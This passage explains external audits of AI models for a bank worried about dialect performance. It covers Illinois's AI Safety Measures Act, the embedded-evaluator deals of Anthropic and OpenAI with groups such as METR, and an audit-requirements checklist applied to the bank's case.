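Illinois's governor signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. That version predates the signed act, so some details may have changed.

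The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework and the act's other requirements for managing catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer may insist on review at its premises and restrict note-taking. An auditor could argue that checking a claim about a model requires testing it, but the bill's rules on auditors' access do not mention activations or weights. The public gets a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Developers must also publish the languages that a model supports, so the bank could learn that the model handles English but not whether it handles Glaswegian.

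Some voluntary arrangements give outsiders more access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators had publicly opposed such ties.

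Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including details of model architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the reason.

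OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four organisations get access to resources such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models' internals, so the programme should provide some evidence of how useful white-box methods are inside a leading developer. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these terms provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to answer the bank's question either.

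### A checklist for the bank's own audit

The bank will have to organise its own audit, and the requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues published in October 2026 can serve as a checklist. They derived 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but only 128 of the 1,720 people invited gave usable responses, and they may have been unusually interested in such audits. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve a real audit. The table applies the most relevant ones to the bank.

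| Requirement | What it means for the dialect audit |
|---|---|
| Define the claim and its limits | State an acceptable gap, such as two percentage points, for typed questions about cards and accounts |
| Cover the relevant groups | Collect enough messages in each dialect to judge it separately |
| Involve affected people | Have dialect speakers write and grade messages |
| Test in more than one way | Add a red-team search to the paired messages |
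| Identify the source of failures | Test spelling, vocabulary and grammar, then ask the developer about internal causes |
| Specify the access needed | List the model version, settings, data and developer documents the audit requires |
| Assess outside components | Include the model, its filters and any speech recogniser, and state how limited access weakens the conclusion |
| Use an independent reviewer | Choose someone with no stake in the result |
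| Repeat the audit | Run the tests again when the model, instructions or customers change |

The requirement on outside components matters most to a company that rents its model, but it has the least support from the survey. Owotogbe and colleagues added it after two practitioners raised the issue, so none of the other practitioners rated it.

The bank can meet most of these requirements with black-box access. It can only partly meet the one on sources of failure, which covers causes inside the model such as shortcuts and unstable features. Its tests might show that dialect spelling triggers the errors. But without the developer's help, it couldn't tell what goes wrong inside the model, or whether an update that improves the scores has removed the cause or only fixed the errors on the tested messages.
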